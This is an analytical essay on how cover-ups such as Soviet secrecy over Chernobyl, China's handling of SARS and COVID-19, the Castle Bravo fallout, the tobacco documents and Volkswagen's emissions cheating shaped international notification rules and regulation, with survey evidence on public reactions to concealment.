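Soviet officials kept the number of people in hospital secret. Minutes of the Politburo's Chernobyl group give 3,454 on 6 May and 10,198 on 12 May, of whom 345 had symptoms of radiation sickness. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), which covers the experts' meeting in Vienna that August, gives about 300 hospital admissions and 203 cases of acute radiation sickness. Alla Yaroshinskaya, the journalist and member of parliament who copied the minutes in 1991, believes that officials emptied the wards by raising the permitted radiation doses tenfold. That may partly explain the difference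 in the totals, but many of the 10,198 were probably in hospital for observation, and the two counts of radiation sickness are much closer.

There is firmer evidence that officials falsified medical records. In a coded telegram on 21 May, the Soviet deputy health minister told doctors how to record patients who had been exposed to radiation but did not have acute radiation sickness. They were to write "vascular dystonia", a nervous complaint, and not mention radiation. This did more lasting damage than keeping the records secret, because a later government can release secret records but cannot easily correct thousands of false diagnoses. The Wilson Center's *Decision Nº 123 of a Government Commission concerning a List of Information* (1987) shows that in September 1987 a government commission also barred the press from publishing which towns had contamination above the permitted level.

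Estimates of the death toll still differ widely. Savranskaya's collection cites a 2005 United Nations study that attributed fewer than 50 deaths directly to radiation and projected 4,000 among clean-up workers and evacuees, while Greenpeace put the number at 200,000. Secrecy is only part of the reason, since a small rise in cancer would be hard to detect even with honest records.

The other secret was a fault in the reactor. Operators shut a reactor down by lowering rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the nuclear reaction going. At Chernobyl, most of the rods had graphite attached below the absorbing part. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there briefly sped up. Under some conditions, an emergency shutdown could cause a power surge. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl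 Accident* (1992) concludes that this was probably the last step before the explosion, though nobody may ever know for certain.

Soviet engineers had found the effect at Ignalina in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes that he never made. On 3 July 1986 Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation, described the fault to the Politburo. The minutes, in the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986), also record his warning that foreign inspectors would "ostracise" this type of reactor. That month the KGB circulated a list of secret subjects, beginning with the true reasons for the accident.

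Seven weeks later, a Soviet delegation presented its findings to foreign experts in Vienna. It mainly blamed the operators. It admitted that the design had flaws, including the reactor's tendency to gain power as its cooling water boiled, but did not mention the fault in the rods. The experts praised the presentation as "frank and open", and it did contain far more than expected. Soviet specialists first acknowledged the rod effect in 1987, and in 1992 the IAEA's safety advisers shifted the emphasis of their report from the operators to the design. A partial account can evidently satisfy even specialists if it is detailed and includes some embarrassing admissions.

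Secrecy inside the Soviet nuclear industry may also have helped cause the accident. Viktor Bryukhanov, the plant's director, told the Politburo that he had never heard of the similar accident at the Leningrad station in 1975.

### The two conventions

Governments negotiated the conventions while the fault in the rods was still secret. In early May the leaders of seven industrial nations asked Moscow to explain the explosion and called for wider guidelines on sharing information through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy in Vienna. Its head, Hans Blix, visited Moscow on 9 May and obtained a promise of information. In his address on 14 May, Gorbachev proposed an international system of prompt warning. On 25 August Blix told the experts in Vienna that schemes for notification and emergency help were ready, according to the British delegate's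 notes (Gittus, 1986, *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident*). Governments adopted both conventions on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

The first is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which came into force on 27 October. The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) sets out its terms. The duty to notify applies to accidents at reactors, fuel plants and waste sites, and to accidents involving the transport of nuclear fuel or the use of radioactive materials in industry, medicine and spacecraft. The accident must also release radioactive material or be likely to, and the material must have crossed a border or be capable of crossing one in a way that could matter for radiation safety in another state.

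The state where the accident happened must then "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what kind of accident it was, when it happened and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must "promptly" follow this with whatever it knows that would help them protect people:

- the known or assumed cause, and how the accident is likely to develop;
- the amount, composition and height of the release;
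- the weather, and the results of radiation monitoring;
- the protective measures it has taken or plans to take.

It must also send updates. The IAEA passes the first warning on to its members and the other parties, and each party must keep a contact point that others can reach at any hour.

These duties leave a government considerable freedom. It must give notice "forthwith", but the convention sets no deadline in hours. The state that had the accident initially decides whether its neighbours could be harmed, and it can mark the details it sends as confidential. It owes the warning to other governments and the IAEA, not to the public, so a government could comply fully without telling its own people about the fallout. The convention would not have required Moscow to report Kyshtym, because the contamination stayed inside Soviet territory. It provides for no inspections or penalties, and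 a state can opt out of binding dispute settlement when it joins.

The list of accidents that states must report does not include those involving nuclear weapons. It does cover accidents at a warship's reactor, because the duty extends to any reactor "wherever located". For accidents outside the list, states "may" notify others but do not have to. The five recognised nuclear powers said in 1986 that they would report weapons accidents voluntarily.

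The second treaty, the Convention on Assistance, lets a country that needs help after a nuclear accident ask other members or the IAEA for experts, equipment or medical treatment. A government that receives a request must quickly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse.

### Did the silence produce the treaties?

The Soviet silence helps explain why governments wrote a rule about notification. Sweden learned of the danger from its own detectors, although Moscow could have warned it by telephone on the Saturday. After the exposure, it would also have been awkward for the Soviet Union to oppose such a rule, and Gorbachev supported one.

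But the IAEA had already drawn up voluntary guidelines after Three Mile Island, on emergency help and on reporting releases that might cross a border, and had published them in 1984 and 1985. The conventions made much of this material binding. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was already available when the problem arose. The silence probably added a reason to make the guidelines compulsory.

It is harder to attribute the speed of the treaty-making to the silence. Three Mile Island is the obvious comparison, since the American public heard about it on the first morning and no treaty followed. About 144,000 people left the area, but the plant released only a small amount of radiation and nobody was injured. Chernobyl differed in its secrecy, scale and international reach, and any one of these differences might explain why it led to a treaty and Three Mile Island did not.

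Like Chernobyl, the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan was very large, but it became public the same day, and most of the fallout that left Japan blew over the Pacific. Governments agreed on an IAEA action plan. Switzerland then proposed tightening the existing safety treaty, but in 2015 the treaty's members adopted only a non-binding declaration. This suggests that an accident's size alone is not enough to produce a new treaty, although the most obvious treaties already existed by 2011.

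Chernobyl, by contrast, disrupted ordinary life in other countries. Swedish farmers in contaminated areas had to keep their cows indoors, and the last grazing restrictions did not end until 25 June. Foreign governments faced angry voters at home, which they had not after Three Mile Island. The speed therefore probably had more to do with the fallout crossing borders than with the silence, though the silence made matters worse. No comparison can fully separate the two, because the fallout that harmed other countries also exposed the silence.

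It also helped that a promise to report accidents requires nothing of a government until something goes wrong, and no one has to rebuild a reactor. Rules on how to run reactors safely took much longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it came into force in October 1996. It covers only civil power plants on land, and its members review one another's reports but cannot punish anyone.

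Soviet secrecy about the control rods may have contributed to that order of events. The governments that met in September 1986 had a report that mainly blamed the operators, and the IAEA's advisers later wrote that they would have written it differently had they known about the rods. The effect was probably modest, because the 1986 report already recommended designing plants to withstand operators' mistakes, and countries with other types of reactor could have argued that the faulty rods were a Soviet problem.

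### The convention since 1986

The notification convention now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. Accidents that meet its conditions are rare, so there have been few chances to see whether governments obey it.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. A damaged reactor would have released other substances too, which suggested that the source was a plant that processes used fuel. French and German experts traced the cloud back towards the southern Urals, and an international team later concluded that the probable source was the Mayak complex, where the Kyshtym tank had exploded sixty years earlier. Russia denied an accident there, and no country notified the IAEA of one.

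It is not clear that anyone broke the convention. The concentrations over Europe were too low to endanger health, so Russia could have argued that the release had no safety significance abroad and that it did not have to warn anyone. Detection had improved since 1986, and scientists in dozens of countries could compare their measurements within weeks. But farmers did not have to bring in their cows because of the ruthenium, and foreign governments did not press Moscow as they had over Chernobyl.

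## SARS and COVID-19, 2002 to 2026: a reporting rule made after one delay and tested by another

Infected travellers can carry evidence of an outbreak across a border, as the wind carried fallout from Chernobyl. This evidence is harder to interpret than fallout, because a doctor abroad who sees a few cases of pneumonia cannot tell where the disease began or how long it has been spreading. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a lung disease caused by a coronavirus, appeared in southern China in November 2002. The Chinese government first reported it to the World Health Organization (WHO) in February 2003, and officials hid the size of the outbreak in Beijing until late April. WHO's final count was 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths. All but 45 of the deaths were in Asia, according to *Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2004), a report by GAO, the US Congress's watchdog.

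### Secrecy in Guangdong

The earliest known SARS patient fell ill in Foshan, Guangdong province. Health workers noticed a "strange disease" by mid-December 2002, and on 2 January 2003 a team of experts concluded that it was viral. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), a report by national and provincial experts went to the provincial health bureau on 27 January marked "top secret", and for three days no official with the authority to open it was available. The bureau then sent a bulletin to hospitals, but most of their staff were on holiday for the Chinese New Year.

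Chinese rules made any infectious disease outbreak a state secret until the health ministry announced it, so doctors and journalists risked punishment if they spoke first. The classification also stopped Guangdong's officials from discussing the disease with other provinces or with neighbouring Hong Kong. On 8 February, rumours of a "deadly flu" began to spread by text message, and three days later the province held a press conference.

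The ministry told WHO on the same day, 11 February, that Guangdong had 305 cases and five deaths, according to WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003). By then 87 days had passed since the first case and 40 since the experts had identified a viral infection. China broke no international rule by waiting. The International Health Regulations then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

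The February report was also too reassuring. On 14 February WHO heard that the outbreak was coming under control, and on 23 February provincial propaganda officials again stopped the press from covering it. Between those dates, a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel while ill. Other guests caught the virus and took it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

WHO issued a worldwide travel warning on 15 March. Places that already had cases by then, such as Hong Kong and Toronto, suffered the worst outbreaks outside mainland China, while countries whose first patients arrived later mostly prevented the disease from spreading. An earlier and franker warning from China would probably have saved lives. But the top-secret report did not mention that the disease was very contagious, so publishing it in January would not have told hospitals everything they needed to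 know.

### Jiang Yanyong and the Beijing figures

SARS reached Beijing by early March, while the National People's Congress was meeting to install a new government. On 3 April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told reporters that the capital had seen 12 cases, three of them fatal. Jiang Yanyong, a semi-retired 71-year-old surgeon at Beijing's leading military hospital, saw him on television and phoned colleagues to check the figures.

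Jiang sent a signed statement to two television stations, which did not use it. Excerpts appeared on 8 April in Time's *Beijing's SARS Attack* (2003). Jiang wrote that one military hospital had admitted 60 SARS patients, seven of whom had died, and that officials had warned hospital leaders about the disease in March but forbidden them to publicise it, "to ensure stability" during the congress. Susan Jakes, the reporter who met him, recalls in Michigan Public's *My meeting with Jiang Yanyong, the Chinese doctor* (2023) that she offered to leave out his name, but he refused because he thought people would be more likely to believe a signed statement.

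Officials at first stood by their low figures. On 9 April a deputy health minister reported a total of 22 cases and added, "Today, the numbers I report are correct," according to Fewsmith's *China's Response to SARS*. By then Jiang knew of at least 120 cases in three military hospitals. The following week WHO inspectors toured hospitals in Beijing. One hospital moved its SARS patients to a hotel before the inspectors came, and another drove its patients around the city in ambulances until they had left. Jiang told Jakes about this, and other doctors and officials confirmed it, most of them anonymously.

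On 20 April the government dismissed Zhang and the mayor of Beijing, Meng Xuenong, and raised the city's count from 37 cases to 339. By the end of the week the new figure had almost tripled, as Time's *How Bad Is It* reported.

Jiang's statement added to other pressure on the government. WHO had advised travellers on 2 April to avoid Hong Kong and Guangdong, and Fewsmith cites a report that the premier, Wen Jiabao, was complaining by 7 April that the military had failed to report its cases. The concealment had also deceived China's own leaders. The army, which ran 16 of Beijing's 175 hospitals, withheld those hospitals' figures from the health ministry until mid-April, and city officials misled the party leadership. An international rule requiring a state to report an outbreak cannot work if the ministry responsible for reporting does not know the facts.

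The Chinese government changed some of its practices. It set up an online system for hospitals to report suspected cases directly to Beijing, and it disciplined nearly 1,000 officials. On 2 May its news agency reported a submarine accident that had killed 70 people, which it would previously have kept secret. But the government also made local officials personally responsible for the number of SARS cases in their areas. The Institute of Medicine report warned that this gave them a new reason to lie. Police also investigated 107 cases of people spreading SARS "rumours" by phone or online.

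Jiang was briefly a national hero. In 2004 he wrote to China's leaders asking them to reconsider the official verdict on the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, whose victims he had treated. The authorities detained him, then kept him under surveillance until he died in March 2023.

### What SARS added to the Regulations

WHO's members adopted new International Health Regulations in May 2005, and these came into force in June 2007. Members had asked for a revision in 1995, before SARS emerged, so the outbreak was only part of the reason for the new rules. In 1998 WHO circulated a draft that would have required governments to report sets of symptoms instead of named diseases. After trials in 22 countries, WHO concluded that this would not work as a legal rule.

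WHO had already described much of the final text in a progress report issued on 24 March 2003, four weeks before Beijing corrected its figures, including criteria for an international emergency, a questionnaire to help governments decide which events to notify, and minimum standards for detecting disease. A 2001 resolution had urged each government to name a contact point. In the report, WHO also identified fear of losing trade and tourism as governments' main reason for concealment. China was one of six countries that had sent written comments on the proposals.

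SARS strengthened the case for letting WHO act when a government stayed silent. The old Regulations gave WHO no way to use reports from journalists, doctors or other unofficial sources. Officials working on the revision had worried that acting on such reports could unjustifiably damage a country's trade. On 16 May 2003, less than a month after the dismissals in Beijing, the director-general proposed adding new powers to a resolution that WHO's board had drafted in January. Under the proposal, WHO would take account of unofficial reports, check them, and alert the world if necessary "after informing the government concerned". On the same terms, it could also send a team to investigate.

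In the 2005 Regulations, governments kept WHO's power to use unofficial reports but weakened its power to investigate on the spot. When WHO asks a government to verify an unofficial report, the government must give an initial reply within 24 hours. If the government turns down WHO's offer to help assess the risk, WHO may tell other countries what it knows, provided the danger is serious enough. But WHO can only offer to help with an investigation on the spot, and the government may refuse.

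The main duty applies to governments, which must assess an unusual health event by answering four questions: whether its impact is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. It must report a few diseases, including SARS, whatever the answers. After notifying WHO, it must keep sending what it knows, including laboratory results and the number of cases and deaths.

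The 24-hour deadline runs from the government's assessment, not from the first case, so a slow or evasive assessment delays it. Governments have up to 48 hours to assess an urgent report. WHO also generally keeps a government's notification confidential from other countries until WHO has declared an emergency, it has confirmed that the disease has spread abroad, or one of a few other conditions is met. Even after sharing a notification with governments, WHO may publish it only if information about the event is already public.

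Like the Early Notification Convention, the Regulations do not provide for compulsory inspections or penalties. A government that thinks another has broken the Regulations can negotiate, or go to arbitration if both sides agree. WHO's strongest power is that its director-general can declare an international emergency over the objections of the country where it began.

### COVID-19: the first weeks

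The hardest test of the new rules began in Wuhan, a city of 11 million people in central China. On 27 December 2019 Zhang Jixian, a lung specialist, reported a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases to the local health authorities. Three days later Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, received a laboratory report that named the SARS coronavirus. She sent a picture of the report to a colleague.

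The picture reached Li Wenliang, a 34-year-old eye doctor at the same hospital, who warned former classmates in a private chat group that SARS had returned. The virus was in fact a close relative of SARS, and Li soon told the group that specialists were still identifying the strain. Screenshots of his messages spread online. On 3 January the police made him sign a reprimand that accused him of making false statements that had disturbed public order. He caught COVID-19 a few days later, apparently from a patient, and died on 7 February. After widespread public anger, a central government inquiry found the reprimand improper, and the Wuhan police withdrew it.

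On 30 December the city's health commission had sent hospitals two urgent notices about the pneumonia, which also leaked. The next day it announced 27 cases. WHO's office in China found the announcement on the commission's website, and WHO headquarters saw a news report that a disease-alert service had picked up. On 1 January WHO used its new power to ask the Chinese government to verify the reports. The Regulations required a first reply within 24 hours, but the government replied on 3 January, reporting 44 cases.

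WHO therefore learned of COVID-19 from public sources, not from a notification. The 2003 proposals were written for this situation, and the rule on unofficial reports worked. Whether China met its duty to notify is harder to judge. Its government could argue that it was still assessing the outbreak, but a cluster that doctors suspected was SARS looks like the kind of event that governments should report at once.

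The government's omissions did more damage than those first few days. According to the announcement of 31 December, investigators had found no clear evidence that the disease spread between people. Officials did not confirm that it did until 20 January. For much of the time in between, Wuhan reported no new cases while the city and provincial legislatures held their annual meetings. The timing recalls the silence around the 2003 congress, although strict rules on which patients counted as cases partly explain the lack of reported cases. Wuhan's mayor later said on television that a local government could release such information only with authorisation.

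Chinese laboratories also held back the virus's genome, which scientists abroad needed to make tests and begin work on vaccines. A Beijing researcher submitted a nearly complete sequence to GenBank, a public database in the United States, on 28 December. GenBank asked for missing technical details, never received them and did not publish the sequence. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had a sequence by 2 January. On 3 January the national health authorities told laboratories not to publish findings about the virus without permission.

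Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, finished his own sequence on 5 January and told the authorities. On 11 January he let Edward Holmes, a colleague in Australia, put it online. The government gave WHO sequences the next day, and the authorities temporarily closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification". The Regulations required governments to share laboratory results where possible, though they did not mention genomes.

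### What the Independent Panel found

In May 2020 WHO's members asked for an independent review of the response to COVID-19. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, reported a year later. It praised doctors in Wuhan for spotting the disease quickly. Its interim report had found that local and national authorities in China could have acted more forcefully in January 2020.

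The panel also found fault outside China. It found that the Regulations slowed WHO down by making it consult governments and wait for evidence when a fast-spreading virus called for precaution. On 22 and 23 January 2020, WHO's emergency committee could not agree whether to recommend declaring an emergency. The director-general declared one on 30 January, and the panel thought he could have done so a week earlier. Earlier disclosure would have given governments more time, but many waited to see what would happen even after they received the warning, and the panel called February a lost month for that reason.

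The panel recommended giving WHO the authority to publish information about a possible pandemic immediately, without a government's approval. It also wanted WHO's experts to be able to visit outbreak sites at short notice. These powers would have gone further than the director-general's 2003 proposals, which required WHO to inform the government first.

### The amendments of 2024 and the Pandemic Agreement

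Governments adopted neither recommendation when they amended the Regulations in June 2024. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), which marks each change in the text, shows that the article on notification is almost the same as before. A government that is unsure whether it has to report an event now "should", rather than "may", keep WHO informed. If a government refuses to cooperate and the risk is great enough, WHO now "should", rather than "may", tell other countries what it knows.

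The amendments also create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a mechanism to help poorer countries pay for disease surveillance. A new committee of all the parties will oversee how governments carry out the Regulations, but the text requires it to be "non-adversarial" and "non-punitive". The amendments came into force for most countries on 19 September 2025, but not for the United States, which had rejected them that July.

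The Pandemic Agreement is a separate treaty that WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* notes that the United States took no part in the final negotiations. The agreement is not yet in force, and countries cannot sign it until members adopt an annex on sharing pathogens, according to PAHO, the WHO office for the Americas. Sixty countries must then ratify it for it to take effect.

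The annex addresses delays like the one in releasing the genome in 2020. Countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and in return would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies make from them. This would give governments an incentive to share, which the Regulations largely lack. But members have struggled to agree on both sides of this exchange, and they missed their first deadline, in May 2026. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September they still disagreed about what a country must do when it detects such a pathogen. They now aim to finish in time for the assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

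### What the duty to notify achieved

The world heard of COVID-19 much sooner than it had heard of SARS. In 2003, China first reported to WHO 40 days after the experts found a viral infection. In 2020, the government replied to WHO seven days after Zhang Jixian raised the alarm. The Regulations partly explain the difference, because they entitled WHO to ask about a leaked report and obliged China to answer. But mobile phones and social media had also made an outbreak harder to hide, and Chinese doctors remembered SARS, and Li's message alarmed people because it mentioned SARS.

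A deadline for the first report had much less effect on what the government said. The government could report to WHO promptly and still leave out how the disease spread. Nobody outside China could check, because foreign scientists had no samples from Wuhan and had to rely on Chinese researchers until travellers fell ill abroad. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January.

The two outbreaks also give mixed evidence on whether exposing a cover-up leads to stronger rules. After SARS, governments gave WHO the power to use unofficial reports, and China's concealment is the most obvious reason they stopped resisting this. After COVID-19, which WHO estimates led to about 15 million deaths in its first two years, they mostly changed "may" to "should" in the rules. The harm and anger were not enough to produce inspections. Relations between China and the United States were far worse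 in 2020 than during SARS, and many governments that criticised Beijing did not want WHO inspectors to have the right to enter their own territory. Poorer countries were also angrier about the unequal supply of vaccines than about the first weeks in Wuhan, and put their effort into the supply problem.

Governments that report honestly can still suffer for it. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron variant, and their government told WHO within days. Dozens of countries then banned flights from southern Africa, although the variant was already circulating in Europe.

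## Cover-ups whose exposure led to stronger rules, 1954 to 2015

The flight bans after Omicron gave governments a reason to keep quiet about the next variant. But keeping quiet is also risky, because someone else may find out. In 1954, outsiders exposed American secrecy about a hydrogen bomb test; in 1994, the tobacco companies' private knowledge about smoking; and in 2014 and 2015, Volkswagen's emissions cheating. Stricter rules followed each time, though they took nine years after the bomb test.

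### The Lucky Dragon and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, in a test called Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The explosion was equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT, though its planners had expected about six million, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The US government had announced only that it would hold tests in the Pacific that year, and it was trying to keep the word "hydrogen" out of public discussion.

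Radioactive coral dust fell on inhabited islands and on the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese tuna boat with a crew of 23. The boat was 14 miles outside the danger area the US Navy had declared. It reached its home port on 14 March with its crew blistered and losing their hair, and the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* first reported the story.

Distillations' *Atomic Tuna* (2026) recounts the series of denials with which the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, responded. The commission called the test "routine". Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, suggested that caustic coral had burned the men and that they must have sailed into the danger area. In private he suspected them of spying for Moscow. Officials also insisted that Pacific fish were safe, but anyone with a Geiger counter could check, and by the end of June hundreds of boats had set off the detectors in Japanese ports. When a cannery on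 the American west coast found three radioactive tuna, the State Department decided not to tell even its own embassy in Tokyo.

The American refusal to disclose what was in the dust, made on security grounds, backfired most, because it gave foreign scientists a reason to work out how the bomb was built. Yasushi Nishiwaki, a biophysicist in Osaka, asked the commission which radioactive elements the dust contained so that doctors could treat the crew, but he never got an answer. Japanese scientists analysed the dust themselves, and Nishiwaki took the results to Europe, where he showed them to Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the wartime American bomb project. Rotblat worked out that the bomb had a uranium shell, which made it much dirtier than its supporters had claimed. He told the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later drafted a manifesto against the new weapons that Albert Einstein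 signed shortly before his death.

The boat's radioman died in September 1954. The United States paid Japan $2 million in January 1955 without admitting liability. By that summer, more than 30 million people in Japan had signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

None of this quickly changed the rules. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing in April 1954, but the American military chiefs rejected the idea within weeks. President Eisenhower was tempted by it, and complained that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", but he was reluctant to overrule the commission. Serious talks began only in 1958 (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). They stalled over underground tests, which could look like earthquakes on monitoring instruments. The United States considered eight to ten inspections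 a year enough and might have accepted five, but the Soviet Union would allow at most three. A summit in 1960 was spoiled when an American spy plane was shot down, and both sides were testing again by the end of 1961. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the negotiators dropped underground tests from the draft, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963.

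The treaty stopped the three powers from testing in the air, in space and under water, which dealt with the fallout that had frightened people, but it let them continue underground. The Lucky Dragon had made fallout a political issue, but other events added to the pressure for a treaty. Radioactive rain from a Soviet test also fell on Japan, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* notes, and in 1959 fallout was found in American wheat and milk, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. President Kennedy also wanted to stop China and others from getting the bomb. A single accident followed by nine years without tests would probably not have led to a treaty, but the three powers held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, and each new series revived the fear.

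### The tobacco documents

Researchers had linked smoking to cancer, and American cigarette companies' sales were falling. The companies privately called this the "1954 emergency" and responded with a joint campaign to persuade smokers that nobody had proved the link. In 1963 the chief lawyer of one company, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a memo that it was in the business of selling "an addictive drug". In April 1994 the heads of seven cigarette companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

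About three weeks later, the New York Times began publishing stories based on Brown & Williamson's internal papers. Merrell Williams, a paralegal, had copied thousands of pages while working for a law firm the company had hired. Someone also anonymously mailed a set to Stanton Glantz, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco. The university put the papers online in 1995.

The US Surgeon General had reported the danger of smoking in 1964, so it was already public by then. The papers added proof that the companies had known about it and lied. This mattered in court, where the companies had defeated almost every claim by arguing that smokers knew the risk and chose to take it.

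States now sued to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers. Lawyers in Mississippi had already planned the first of these suits before the leak. Minnesota's suit then forced the companies to hand over tens of millions more pages. In November 1998 the four largest companies settled with 46 states. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop advertising with billboards and cartoon characters, shut down their joint lobbying and research bodies, and put their documents online. A broader bill had failed in the Senate that June, and Congress did not give the federal drug regulator lasting authority over tobacco until 2009.

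Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) had already asked for an international treaty in 1996, when most of the documents were still in company files, but the documents influenced what went into it. In 2000 an expert inquiry used them to show that tobacco companies had worked for years to undermine WHO. *Trust Us*, a report by the British campaign group ASH, argued that companies with such a history should have no part in the negotiations. The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which WHO's members adopted in May 2003, obliges governments to protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests. Few treaties contain a similar clause, and it is hard to imagine governments agreeing to it without the documents. *Global health governance and the commercial sector* explains that historians know of the companies' campaign against the convention mainly because litigation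 had opened the files.

The United States, whose courts had forced the documents out, signed the convention in 2004 and never ratified it.

### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen began selling "clean diesel" cars in the United States in 2008. Their software detected official laboratory tests from signals such as speed and steering wheel position, and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

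Researchers exposed this by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, knew that diesel cars in Europe polluted more on the road than in tests. It expected American models to be cleaner, because American limits were stricter, and hoped the comparison would shame European regulators. It hired a team at West Virginia University, which put portable instruments in three cars and drove them around California. Two were Volkswagens that passed in the laboratory, but on the road one gave off up to 35 times the legal limit and the other up to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

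The team published its results in May 2014. It had found the excess but not its cause, and Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical faults. The company recalled cars for a repair that made little difference. Regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 models, and on 3 September 2015 the company admitted to them that it had installed cheating software. The US Environmental Protection Agency made this public on 18 September. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

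In the United States, Volkswagen agreed in 2016 to spend up to $14.7 billion on buying back or repairing cars, compensating owners and cleaning up pollution. The next year it pleaded guilty to crimes and paid another $4.3 billion in penalties. Two employees went to prison. Owners in Europe, where most of the cars were, received much less than American owners.

The European Union was already changing its emissions tests when the scandal broke. Its scientists had reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted several times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road, and governments had approved the outline of a road test in May 2015. In October, a month after the scandal broke, they set looser limits for the test than the European Commission had proposed, allowing new models to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit at first and 1.5 times from 2020. The scandal had more influence on a 2018 law that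 allows the Commission to check cars already on sale, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

Europe's experience before and after September 2015 is about the closest thing to a fair test of whether deceit strengthens the response to a harm. Officials had known about the pollution for four years and moved slowly. After they learned that a manufacturer had lied to them, they gave the Commission powers over manufacturers that national governments had long kept. The tobacco case is similar, since the public had known about the cancer risk for thirty years and the companies had paid little in court. In both cases people were reacting to the lie as well as the harm. However, the American penalties also put pressure on Europe, and the states' new legal strategy against the tobacco companies might have won some money without the leak.

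### Does a cover-up anger people more than the original wrong?

Experiments give only a rough answer. In the most useful one, *Evaluating the expected effects of disclosure of patient safety incidents* (Ock, Choi and colleagues, 2018), interviewers showed 700 South Koreans eight invented medical cases. The cases varied in how badly the patient was hurt, how clear the doctor's error was, and whether the doctor told the patient about it. Disclosure raised trust in the doctor by 1.24 points on a ten-point scale, while major rather than minor harm lowered it by 1.85. The gap was much wider for lawsuits, where silence multiplied the odds that a respondent would want to sue by about 2.4 and major harm multiplied them by 23. The figure for silence is probably too high, because the doctors who disclosed also apologised and promised compensation. But the experiment may also understate the effect of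 a cover-up, because the silent doctors had not told an elaborate lie that was later exposed.

Americans judge secret foreign operations in much the same way. Myrick, in *Why So Secretive?* (2020), ran three survey experiments with 1,000 adults each, about imaginary interventions against a dictator or in a civil war. Secrecy lowered approval by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale when respondents did not yet know the outcome. Once they knew, the effect shrank to between 0.2 and 0.3 points, while success raised approval by 1.2 points. Secrecy that served no military purpose lowered approval more, by about 0.9 points before respondents knew the outcome and 0.5 after. Myrick's *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* (2023) similarly found that people object more to secret talks when the purpose is to avoid criticism at home. Most cover-ups of accidents are also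 meant to avoid such criticism.

Deception may do more lasting damage than these averages suggest. In a laboratory study by Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, participants who lost trust in someone because of untrustworthy behaviour regained it after a run of good behaviour, but those who had also been deceived never fully did, even after an apology and a promise.

The evidence on whether companies benefit from confessing early is mixed. *Softening the blow* (2013) found that confessing made no difference to firms with a good reputation but considerably helped others. *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure* found a benefit when a firm had done something immoral, but none when its product was faulty. Denial can also help the accused. Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017) tested responses to an accusation of corruption and reported the result in their title, *Denial outperforms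 apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*. Williamson's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* describes a survey experiment in which politicians kept more support by falsely calling a true scandal fake than by apologising or staying silent, though this worked less well against video. Strauss, the tobacco companies and Volkswagen all denied the charges for a while, and each faced evidence that was hard to dismiss: radioactive fish, the tobacco companies' internal memos, and exhaust measurements that other laboratories could repeat.

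These experiments are weak evidence for a claim about international rules because they mostly measured trust, approval, and what people said they would buy or whom they would sue, rather than support for a new law. Montgomery (2022) also points out in *Concerted Collusion* that cover-ups are not suited to experiments. The available evidence suggests that the harm usually affects people's reactions more than the concealment does, but that concealment makes those reactions worse.

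### When exposure strengthens the response

The table sets these three cases beside the earlier ones. The brackets after each disclosure lag give the recipient.

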